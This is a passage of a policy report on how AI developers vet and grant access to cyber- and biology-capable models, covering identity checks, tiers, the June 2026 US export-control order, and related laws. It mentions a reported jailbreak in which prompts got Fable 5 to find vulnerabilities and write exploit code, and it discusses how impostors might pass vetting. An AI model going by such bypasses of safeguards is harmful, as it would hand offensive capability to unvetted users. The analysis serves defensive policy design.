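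Google has not published tiers within Fairwind like those of the other two companies, although only some partners get its specialized cyber models. It has also used the program to decide who gets a new general model first, releasing Gemini 4 Argon initially to selected defenders in October (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). In November, it opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). Giving defenders a model first protects them only while attackers lack a comparable one.

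### Separate programs for biology

Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the safeguards on biology, so a penetration tester with Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier is subject to the same biology filters as any other customer. Researchers who need access for biology work apply instead to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Keeping the fields separate limits the access that one mistaken approval or stolen account can give. It also reflects the use-case policy, since having a security job is not evidence that someone needs help with a biological virus.

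OpenAI also has a separate route. According to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use, then allows more detailed answers in dual-use areas. OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biology and drug discovery. The model left research preview in September and is now available worldwide to eligible organizations, according to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

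These programs could become less effective as general models improve. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, warns that frontier systems may be able to approximate restricted biological tools from published papers and open-source software. They may also help users recover abilities that developers deliberately removed from a model. A developer that restricts a specialized tool therefore has to check whether its publicly available general model can do much of the same work.

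### What no tier allows

Anthropic prohibits some cyber activity at every level:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that its users can't reach it
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request that states a malicious intent

Its general usage policy still applies in full. Under Red Team Access, the real-time filters still block actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

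OpenAI prohibits anything that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorization or exceeds it. Approved customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for others. OpenAI's biology program blocks answers associated with weapons even after approval. Google also forbids partners to share or sell access, and requires authorization for any simulated attack.

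Rules that apply to everyone and rules that depend on authorization need different enforcement. A ban on denial-of-service attacks applies regardless of who is asking, so a filter can enforce it from the request alone, though it will also refuse an engineer who wants to test how much traffic her own website can handle. Enforcing a ban on unauthorized testing requires knowing whether the system's owner has agreed, which a customer's request to break into a server cannot prove. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the model has to rely on the customer's claim of approval when the request arrives.

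## Vetting an applicant

A model can't verify whether the owner of a server has agreed to an attack on it, so developers do most of their checking when a customer applies for access. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI publishes the steps of its Daybreak application but fewer of the criteria.

### The account and the applicant

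Developers approve an account rather than a whole company. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account, which its employees use directly, and its Console account, which its software uses through the API, as separate organizations. Approval of one doesn't extend to the other, so a company that applied from the wrong one has to apply again. An owner or administrator submits a single application for each organization. Anthropic wants that person to use an email address at the organization's own domain if it has one.

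These rules make it harder for a junior employee to obtain offensive tools in an employer's name. They do less to show that management knows about the application, since the administrator at a small company may just be whoever opened the account. Customers who use Claude through a cloud provider run a command to prove that they administer the cloud account.

OpenAI lets any employee start an enterprise application for Daybreak, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Its procedure for the biology model GPT-Rosalind is closer to two-party authorization. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a verified member with authority to represent the organization applies, and after the review a verified owner or administrator separately accepts the terms and authorizes activation. The published steps don't prevent an owner from both applying and authorizing activation,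 so they limit ordinary employees more than owners.

### Proof of identity

Both companies use the same supplier, Persona, to check identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need the physical document and a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. The check usually takes under five minutes. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It refuses photocopies, scans, digital licences, and non-government cards such as student cards and employee badges.

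Requiring the physical document should stop someone who has only bought scans of stolen passports, and the selfie ties the document to the person at the camera. Neither would stop an accomplice who is paid to pass the check and then hand over the account. Because both companies rely on Persona, a forged document that passes its checks at one might also pass at the other.

OpenAI collects more from individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, KYC checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI refuses anyone under 18, and applicants can't start the identity check until they have an eligible paid plan and a registered hardware security key.

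OpenAI also limits how many organizations one person can verify. Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025) reported that one ID could verify one organization every 90 days. Each person can now verify only one account or organization, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, and OpenAI may block access for people who attempt several. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that tying each developer to one client organization would help OpenAI vet organizations. The limit forces an attacker to find a new person for every account. It also inconveniences consultants who set up accounts for several clients, because each client has to find someone else to verify.

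NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for three identity assurance levels. At level 1, a service gathers evidence that the claimed identity exists and takes some steps to link the applicant to it. Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks on it. Level 3 adds an on-site session in which a trained staff member deals with the applicant directly and collects a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image.

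Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published which NIST level their identity checks meet. Comparing a live face with a government document resembles level 2, but one document and a selfie may not be enough evidence for it, and a check done entirely from home can't reach level 3. A developer could reasonably require level 3 for its most dangerous tier. Specialized Access is small enough that few people would have to attend in person. Level 3 would still establish only who the applicant is, and NIST covers later sign-ins separately.

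### Proof that the organization exists

Organizations give Anthropic their legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records, screen it for compliance risks, and ask for evidence that the applicant can act for it. For Daybreak, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of KYC. Persona emails the contact named in the application to complete the check, and OpenAI then assesses eligibility and suitability itself.

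A valid registration number shows only that the company exists. Many countries publish these numbers, so an impostor could enter a real company's number. The reviewer therefore has to check that the applicant is connected to the company, for example through its email domain or by contacting it at an address found independently. An attacker can also register a new company cheaply. Anthropic requires some small testing firms to have been registered for at least a year, which excludes a company set up last week but not a dormant one that an attacker has bought.

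### Proof of the work

For Defense Access, applicants describe their security work and how they will use Claude. AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, applied in May 2026 under the earlier single-level program. Its author had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help analyse a worm that searched computers for the login tokens of AI coding tools, including Claude Code, but the safeguards blocked the request. The application cited the author's published article on the worm and analyses by three security companies. After approval, the author sent the same question again and got the technical explanation.

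Published work is useful evidence because a reviewer can read it and an impostor can't quickly produce years of it. It shows skill and interest more than good intentions. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certification directory, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

Red Team Access requires more, and Anthropic has separate requirements for four kinds of applicant.

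| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| In-house red team | Proof of the organization's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that each test has advance authorization; and either certified testers, public work or a redacted internal test report |
| Established testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
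| Smaller testing firm without any of those | Registration at least one year old; public information about its testing services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, without the proof of a security program |

CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities, and FIRST is an international association of incident response teams. CREST is an industry body that accredits testing firms and certifies individual testers. CHECK is the British government's scheme for firms that test its systems, and FedRAMP 3PAOs are the firms that assess cloud services for US agencies. An in-house team can prove it has a security program with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 Type II report, both of which involve an outside auditor. Anthropic also accepts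 the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure must also be listed in their sector's registry.

Accreditation is the strongest evidence a testing firm can offer, because another body has already examined the firm and could withdraw its approval. The recent CVE credit seems the weakest. A credit usually shows that the firm found a flaw and reported it, which is evidence of its conduct as well as its skill. But AI has made flaws much easier to find, so a newcomer with modest skill could soon earn a credit. One credit excuses a firm from all four of the requirements for smaller firms. Anthropic could fix this by asking for several credits over a longer period.

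Common certificates for penetration testers, such as OSCP and GPEN, require passing an exam in breaking into systems, which a criminal could also pass. They are still useful because they tie the application to named people.

### Proof of authority over the systems

Evidence that a firm does penetration testing doesn't show that it has permission to attack a particular system. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that they have advance authorization, but its list for testing firms doesn't include this confirmation. A small firm may submit a redacted statement of work, in which a client agrees what the firm will test, but this shows at most that one client agreed to one test. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, and makes the customer responsible for staying within that limit.

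Developers could check some of this themselves. Companies that issue security certificates for websites routinely have applicants place a code on the site or in its address records, which only someone who controls the domain can do. A developer could require the same before a model attacks a public website, and a client could place the code on behalf of its hired testers. The method would be awkward for internal networks and would not work for research on software the tester has downloaded, where there may be no owner to ask.

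### The security attestation

Applicants also attest, or formally state, that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires multi-factor sign-in and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days, and will tighten both rules on 15 December. For Red Team Access, organizations attest to phishing-resistant sign-in, weekly key replacement, accounts on their own domain, devices they control, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

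Both companies verify some requirements directly and accept the customer's attestation for others. A false attestation gives the developer grounds to remove the customer, but only once the developer discovers it.

| Requirement | Where it applies | How the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on staff | Anthropic's Red Team Access | The customer's statement |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Anthropic's Red Team Access | The customer's statement |
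| API keys switched off | Red Team workspaces in Anthropic's Console | Anthropic keeps the workspace inactive until it meets the requirement |
| Physical security key | Individuals with Daybreak Blue | The key supplies signed information about its model when the user registers it |
| Approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API, by default | OpenAI requires the customer's address to be on an allowlist |

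OpenAI requires the security key to be a physical device whose secret the owner can't copy or back up. A login credential saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, and OpenAI currently excludes two models of physical key, the TrustKey T110 and T120. OpenAI can therefore tell that the account has a suitable key, but not who has the key.

The developer can generally check settings on its own systems but has to trust the customer about everything else. An outside audit could reduce how much it takes on trust. Anthropic already accepts a SOC 2 Type II report as evidence of an in-house team's security program, and it could ask larger applicants to point to the pages that support each attested control. Three-person firms seldom have such a report, so the developer would have to spot-check them, perhaps by asking a few applicants a month for proof that the controls exist.

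### The decision

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although Red Team reviews are currently taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait if they qualify for it. OpenAI gives no target for Daybreak.

Reviews can be much faster than the target times. AppSec Santa applied at noon and received approval at 3:27 p.m., although the program promised an answer within two business days. The author took this as a sign that public, demonstrable work under an organization's name was the deciding factor. This is one case from a program that has since changed, and a quick approval of a genuine researcher does not show how often reviewers approve impostors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published its approval rates or the results of any test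 with fake applications.

### Reapplying, and the Daybreak fault

Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. They can't edit or cancel a submitted application, so a wrong account or a broken link can delay them by a week or more.

It is difficult to decide how many attempts to allow each applicant. Suppose a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of approval on each attempt and an honest one has a 90% chance. If reviewers judged every application afresh, a malicious applicant who applied weekly would have a 94% chance of getting in within six months. With only three attempts, that chance would be 27%, while 99.9% of honest applicants would succeed. Three attempts look like a good compromise if honest applicants fail by chance, for example because of a blurry photograph. But repeated attempts don't help an honest applicant who fails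 for the same reason every time.

Individuals with access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue discovered on or around 19 August 2026 that they had lost it. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user had completed verification only eight days earlier, and others had had access for weeks. A notice in the thread attributed the loss to a technical issue affecting "a limited set of users", who would have to verify their identity again.

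OpenAI later said it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It called this its own error and apologized. The wording suggests that the original approvals were defective and the removals corrected them, but OpenAI hasn't published what went wrong, how many accounts it affected, or whether anyone had misused them.

Some users could not regain access. One wrote that Persona accepted the ID but OpenAI still marked the verification as failed, and that a third failure disabled the process. Another said they were locked out after three rejections. A user who had held access for more than a month quoted support staff as confirming that the technical issue had caused the loss, but saying they could not restore the old result or change the new one. People who reapplied successfully had little reason to post, so the thread can't be used to estimate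 how many failed. Some of those who failed may have been ineligible under the current requirements, but they couldn't find out because OpenAI doesn't give details of the checks behind a decision.

OpenAI doesn't let its support staff override a verification decision. This protects them from pressure and bribery by attackers, who could otherwise bypass the checks by persuading one agent to grant access. But it leaves nobody to correct an error in the checks. ryanlldridge, a user of the same forum, ran into this problem with the separate verification of API organizations. The user submitted an image of an ID instead of a photograph of the physical card, and the organization could not try again even after the user learned what the mistake was.

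Anthropic provides a form for people who have used up their attempts at the identity check. A developer could allow appeals while still banning overrides by support staff if it sent them to two reviewers outside the support team, who would see the original evidence and have to agree. After a fault of its own, the developer could also use its records to recheck the affected customers before cutting them off, but it or its supplier would have to keep identity records for longer.

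### Working for clients

A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a separate approval, which it can apply for once it holds any tier. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. The firm also names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. It can remove a firm that serves clients without this approval. When a company hires an outside testing firm, that firm has to apply, not the company.

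A separate approval makes sense because the developer has examined the firm but none of its clients. A client could be a criminal who orders a "test" of somebody else's network. Anthropic's questions deal mainly with how output reaches the client, so the firm is still responsible for checking that clients own what they want tested.

OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work. In June 2026 it launched a separate Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for vetted security companies that help protect their customers' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

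### Vetting for biology research

In biology, OpenAI puts more weight on the applicant's institution than on the applicant's skill. For access to its general models with fewer biological restrictions, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory asking about viral proteins would meet that last requirement more easily than a marketing agency asking the same question. The requirements include no proof of skill equivalent to a CVE credit or a testers' exam.

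The customer also warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls on insider risk (such as periodic access reviews), and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must notify OpenAI of any suspected unauthorized access or misuse within 24 hours. Providing false information is a material breach of the contract. Customers other than some government bodies must also cover third-party claims arising from misuse. These terms give an institution a financial reason to supervise its researchers, but OpenAI still depends on the institution's account of its own controls.

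GPT-Rosalind has its own application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, which listed three criteria for joining the model's research preview: public benefit, strong governance and secure access. Applicants completed an identity check and gave business details after submitting the form. At US universities without an enterprise agreement, the head of a laboratory or a designated lead applies on the laboratory's behalf. OpenAI doesn't extend one laboratory's approval to another on the basis of a university email address alone, which matters because thousands of students and staff may share a domain.

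### A small firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose a two-year-old penetration-testing firm with three staff and no accreditation wants Red Team Access. It first needs a Console or Claude Enterprise account, because Anthropic limits Team plan customers to Defense Access. The director signs in as administrator with an email address at the firm's domain and chooses business verification, because individual verification would rule out Red Team Access. The director then presents a passport, takes a selfie if Persona requests one, and enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number.

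The firm should next check whether it can use the simpler route for established firms. One of its testers may have a recent CVE credit, but unless the credit is in the firm's own name, the firm has to meet all four requirements for smaller firms. Its registration is old enough, and a page on its website describing its services should count as public information. Two of its three staff need offensive security certificates, ideally ones that a reviewer can look up in the issuer's directory. Finally, it needs a document from the last 12 months, such as a test report with the client's details blacked out.

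A client reference would be better evidence than the report, because a reviewer can contact the client. An impostor could buy an old company, build a website and write a convincing report with the client's name removed. Finding two certified testers willing to lend their names would be harder, unless the impostor used their names without asking. Anthropic could prevent that by having each named tester, as well as the director, complete the identity check.

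The attestation may be the most demanding part for a firm this small. All three staff need phishing-resistant sign-in and firm-controlled devices, so nobody can work from a personal laptop. The firm also has to limit outgoing connections from its network. It would be awkward for the founders to run background checks on each other, and an outside screening company would give more credible results.

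If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits, with a target of two days. This access will help with defensive tasks, but the safeguards will still block most offensive work. The firm can't yet use it for client work, which provides all its income. Its usual work, with its own testers running Claude and writing the reports, fits the managed-service category.

If every review met its target time, the firm would have Defense Access after two days and could have its client service approved about a week later. Red Team Access would follow after two weeks, probably later given current delays. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a service approved under Defense Access can move to the higher tier without a new application, so the firm should ask before promising clients anything. If Anthropic turns down the Red Team application, the firm keeps Defense Access and can reapply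 after seven days, perhaps with a client reference or a CVE credit in its own name.

Only people on the team named in the application can use Red Team Access. If the third employee is the one without a certificate, the firm would fall below the requirement as soon as either of the others left, and Anthropic might not find out unless it checked again.

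## Government rules on who may have access

Developers vet most customers themselves, but the US government has also acted as an approver for the strongest models. In June 2026 it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models.

### The June 2026 directive

In April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. The order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing regime, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company.

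Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* records that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any foreign national to use either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic cut off both models for every customer that night.

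Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick named only the two newest models, and some early partners kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*.

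Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes his letter, which also exempted those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so the version with strong safeguards stayed off for everyone while chosen customers regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. This suggests that the government trusted a list of known customers more than it trusted Anthropic's filters.

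Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

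### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic shut out its American customers too because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The legal category is also harder to check than nationality. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and organizations not incorporated in the United States. The rule would have let a French engineer with US permanent residence use Fable 5, but not a French colleague on a temporary work visa.

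The identity checks that developers use for their trusted access programs would not have reliably shown whether a user was a US citizen or resident. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship, and a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder has US residence. A network address gives only a rough location.

Many requests come through software rather than from someone signing in. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company would have to control API calls, AI agents and any internal tool that passes prompts to a restricted model. If 300 employees use such a tool through one API key, the model's developer sees one customer. Only the employer could tell which of the 300 were foreign nationals, and it would have to stop the tool from forwarding their requests.

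Anthropic said its models were deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale even an accurate check would let many people through. If a model had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and a check wrongly passed 1% of those it should stop, half a million foreign nationals would still have access. Each of them could put the developer in breach of the order.

The June clearance avoided this problem by approving organizations along with their foreign staff. Anthropic then only had to know whether an account belonged to a listed institution, which it could tell because it already vetted Mythos customers one organization at a time. A developer could prepare for another such order by recording where each business customer is incorporated and building a way to switch off one model for chosen organizations. That would keep some business customers connected but would not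 help individual subscribers.

Anthropic widened its use of identity checks soon afterwards. From 8 July it could ask users for a government ID and a facial image in some circumstances, partly so that people whose accounts it had flagged could appeal. NDTV reported that an Anthropic employee said the change was unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

According to Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would be used by or diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. An official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems,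 which might take a few weeks.

The administration had other reasons to worry. During a test run with US intelligence agencies, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, although the official who disclosed this did not claim that the model could also have exploited them in that time. Semafor also reported concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

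The other company was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Its researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

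If those results are right, attackers could still get everything in the Amazon report while Fable 5 was blocked. But the results come from a developer's tests of its own product and cover only the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, accepting that it would also block harmless coding requests more often.

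More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar argument in an open letter on 14 June. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They asked the government to lift the order, which they thought could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

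The order seems poorly matched to the evidence behind it. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5, but the model with powerful offensive abilities was Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use. The government could have asked Anthropic to hold back Fable 5 and reviewed the list of Mythos partners separately. In the government's defence, officials could not be sure on 12 June that the finding was minor, and a pause does less harm than wrongly dismissing a serious finding. Eighteen days is also fast for a government review. But customers had no warning, and the letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern that it could respond to.

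Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and technical evidence, and warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to everyone. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who in the administration would decide.

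### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to issue Lutnick's order. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that industry has relied widely on those opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in named countries, while his order covered every foreign person.

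The government's strongest reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could distill the model by training its own on the answers it receives. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from a finished program, which engineers can sometimes do with difficulty. Yet the export rules don't treat giving the program to a foreign national in the United States as an export of the source code.

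Giving a foreign employee direct access to a model's weights, however, probably does count as an export to their home country, even inside an American office, because the employee then has the technology itself. If BIS controlled a model's weights, the second approver for a request to use them would also have to know whether the requester needed a licence.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

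### Government review of individual applicants

The government's involvement in choosing customers did not end with the export controls. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI described this as a short-term step that should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government chose the companies or why it left others out (The News International, 2026, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*).

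Anthropic has since made government review a permanent part of Specialized Access, its highest cybersecurity tier, which covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids. It examines every application together with the US government. Across its cybersecurity program, Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the abilities, and the risk that a government could compel the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

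A government reviewer may have intelligence, unavailable to a second reviewer at Anthropic, that a company is a front or that a foreign state controls it. Neither fact would show up in a business registry. The government reviewer also has no sales target. But governments have interests of their own. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. A European grid operator might also hesitate to tell American officials which parts of its network it needs to attack.

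Anthropic has not published what the government checks, whether it can veto an applicant, or how a rejected applicant could challenge its view. 

The British defence think tank RUSI raises the same problem in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded. It contrasts the June executive order, which uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government previews, with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to demand information and evaluate models are published in the AI Act.

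### What the law requires

No law in the EU, California or New York specifically requires a second approver for access to model weights. The main laws on frontier models let developers choose their controls.

| Measure | Legal force | Staff access | Customer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their infrastructure | No identity check |
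| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | Named people only, with multi-factor sign-in and regular audits | Vetted users as one possible safeguard |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | No identity check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California's | No identity check |
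| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal-control standards due by 31 January 2027 | Not yet clear |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on access. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give access to unreleased weights only to people and software that need it, and to audit the list of those authorized at least every six months. They also agree to run background checks on staff who could obtain the weights. These measures don't require a colleague to approve each use, a safeguard Anthropic and OpenAI say they use. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must satisfy Article 55 of the EU AI Act in another way.

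SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Promising two-party authorization in the framework therefore makes a voluntary control a legal duty, which gives developers some reason to keep their promises vague. A developer can still change the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

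Under SB 53, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Signatories of the EU code agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### Voluntary commitments and cloud customers

The White House accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could produce more specific rules for staff. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could sample access requests and check that a second person approved each one, which outsiders can't do now. The commitments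 are voluntary, so the standards will matter most if customers, insurers or later laws rely on them.

After the June episode, Anthropic separately promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards, and notify them of significant jailbreaks.

US proposals on KYC have focused on companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal was aimed at people who might build a dangerous model on rented servers, and would have done little about those who use one through an API. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

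The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress when Mayer Brown wrote in June, would let BIS regulate remote access to export-controlled items. The firm reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that power today. If Congress passed it, a future order against a model's foreign users would have a stronger legal basis, and developers would have more reason to find out who those users are.

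## Assigning and securing approved accounts

After a developer approves an organization, an administrator usually still has to turn on the stronger abilities for particular employees. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval. A workspace owner enables it for chosen users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and an owner of the API organization enables it separately for chosen projects. Codex users who sign in with ChatGPT also have to flip a switch before making a request, or they get the ordinary safeguards.

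Anthropic turns access on automatically for its smaller plans. On a Team plan, everyone in the company gets it, including people who do no security work, although Team customers can have only Defense Access. Claude Enterprise customers assign their tier to a role, while Console customers assign it to a workspace, a separate area of the account with its own members and API keys.

### Three approvals for one test

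An employee's use of an offensive tool can therefore need the agreement of three parties.

| Party | What it decides | How often | What enforces the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Whether the organization qualifies, and for which tier | Once, with later reviews | The developer's own systems |
| The customer's administrator | Which employees get the tier | When someone joins or leaves the team | The developer's own systems |
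| Someone with authority over the target system | Whether a test may go ahead | Every test | The customer's own discipline |

Account approval is a weaker control than the two-party authorization that guards model weights, because a customer's employee keeps access until an administrator removes it. Only the system's owner makes a new decision each time, and that decision isn't visible to the model.

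One person can also fill two of these roles. In a three-person testing firm, the director may apply for access, assign it as administrator and run the tests, but the client still has to permit each test. An in-house test may have no second party. At a small company, a head of IT who administers the Claude account and has authority over the servers could assign the access and authorize the test alone. Anthropic requires someone to authorize each in-house test in advance, but that person doesn't have to be different from the tester or the administrator.

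An open-source maintainer with individual access holds every role except the developer's. That matters less when the maintainer is testing their own code.

OpenAI tells organizations to name both a reviewer and the person running the first piece of work before that work starts. The reviewer checks the results but doesn't have to approve the work beforehand. A developer could go further by asking a second administrator to confirm each new member of an offensive team. Very small firms have no second administrator, so the developer might instead email the company officer named in the application.

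### Seats and workspaces

Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. Every organization administrator takes up a seat because, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, administrators automatically become administrators of every workspace and can't leave one while they hold that role. A company with 12 administrators therefore has 63 Red Team seats left for its testers, or 13 Specialized seats.

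A customer may add only people on the team named in its application, but administrators get seats automatically. A finance manager who administers the account would therefore hold a Red Team seat without being a tester. Customers can fix this by having fewer administrators, and the cap gives them a reason to do so.

If a company with all 25 Specialized seats taken promotes one more employee to administrator, every workspace loses the program's access until the company is back within the limit. This could happen in the middle of a test. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, only the organization's administrators or owners can see or manage these grants, so the testers can't restore access themselves. Leaving a few seats free would be sensible.

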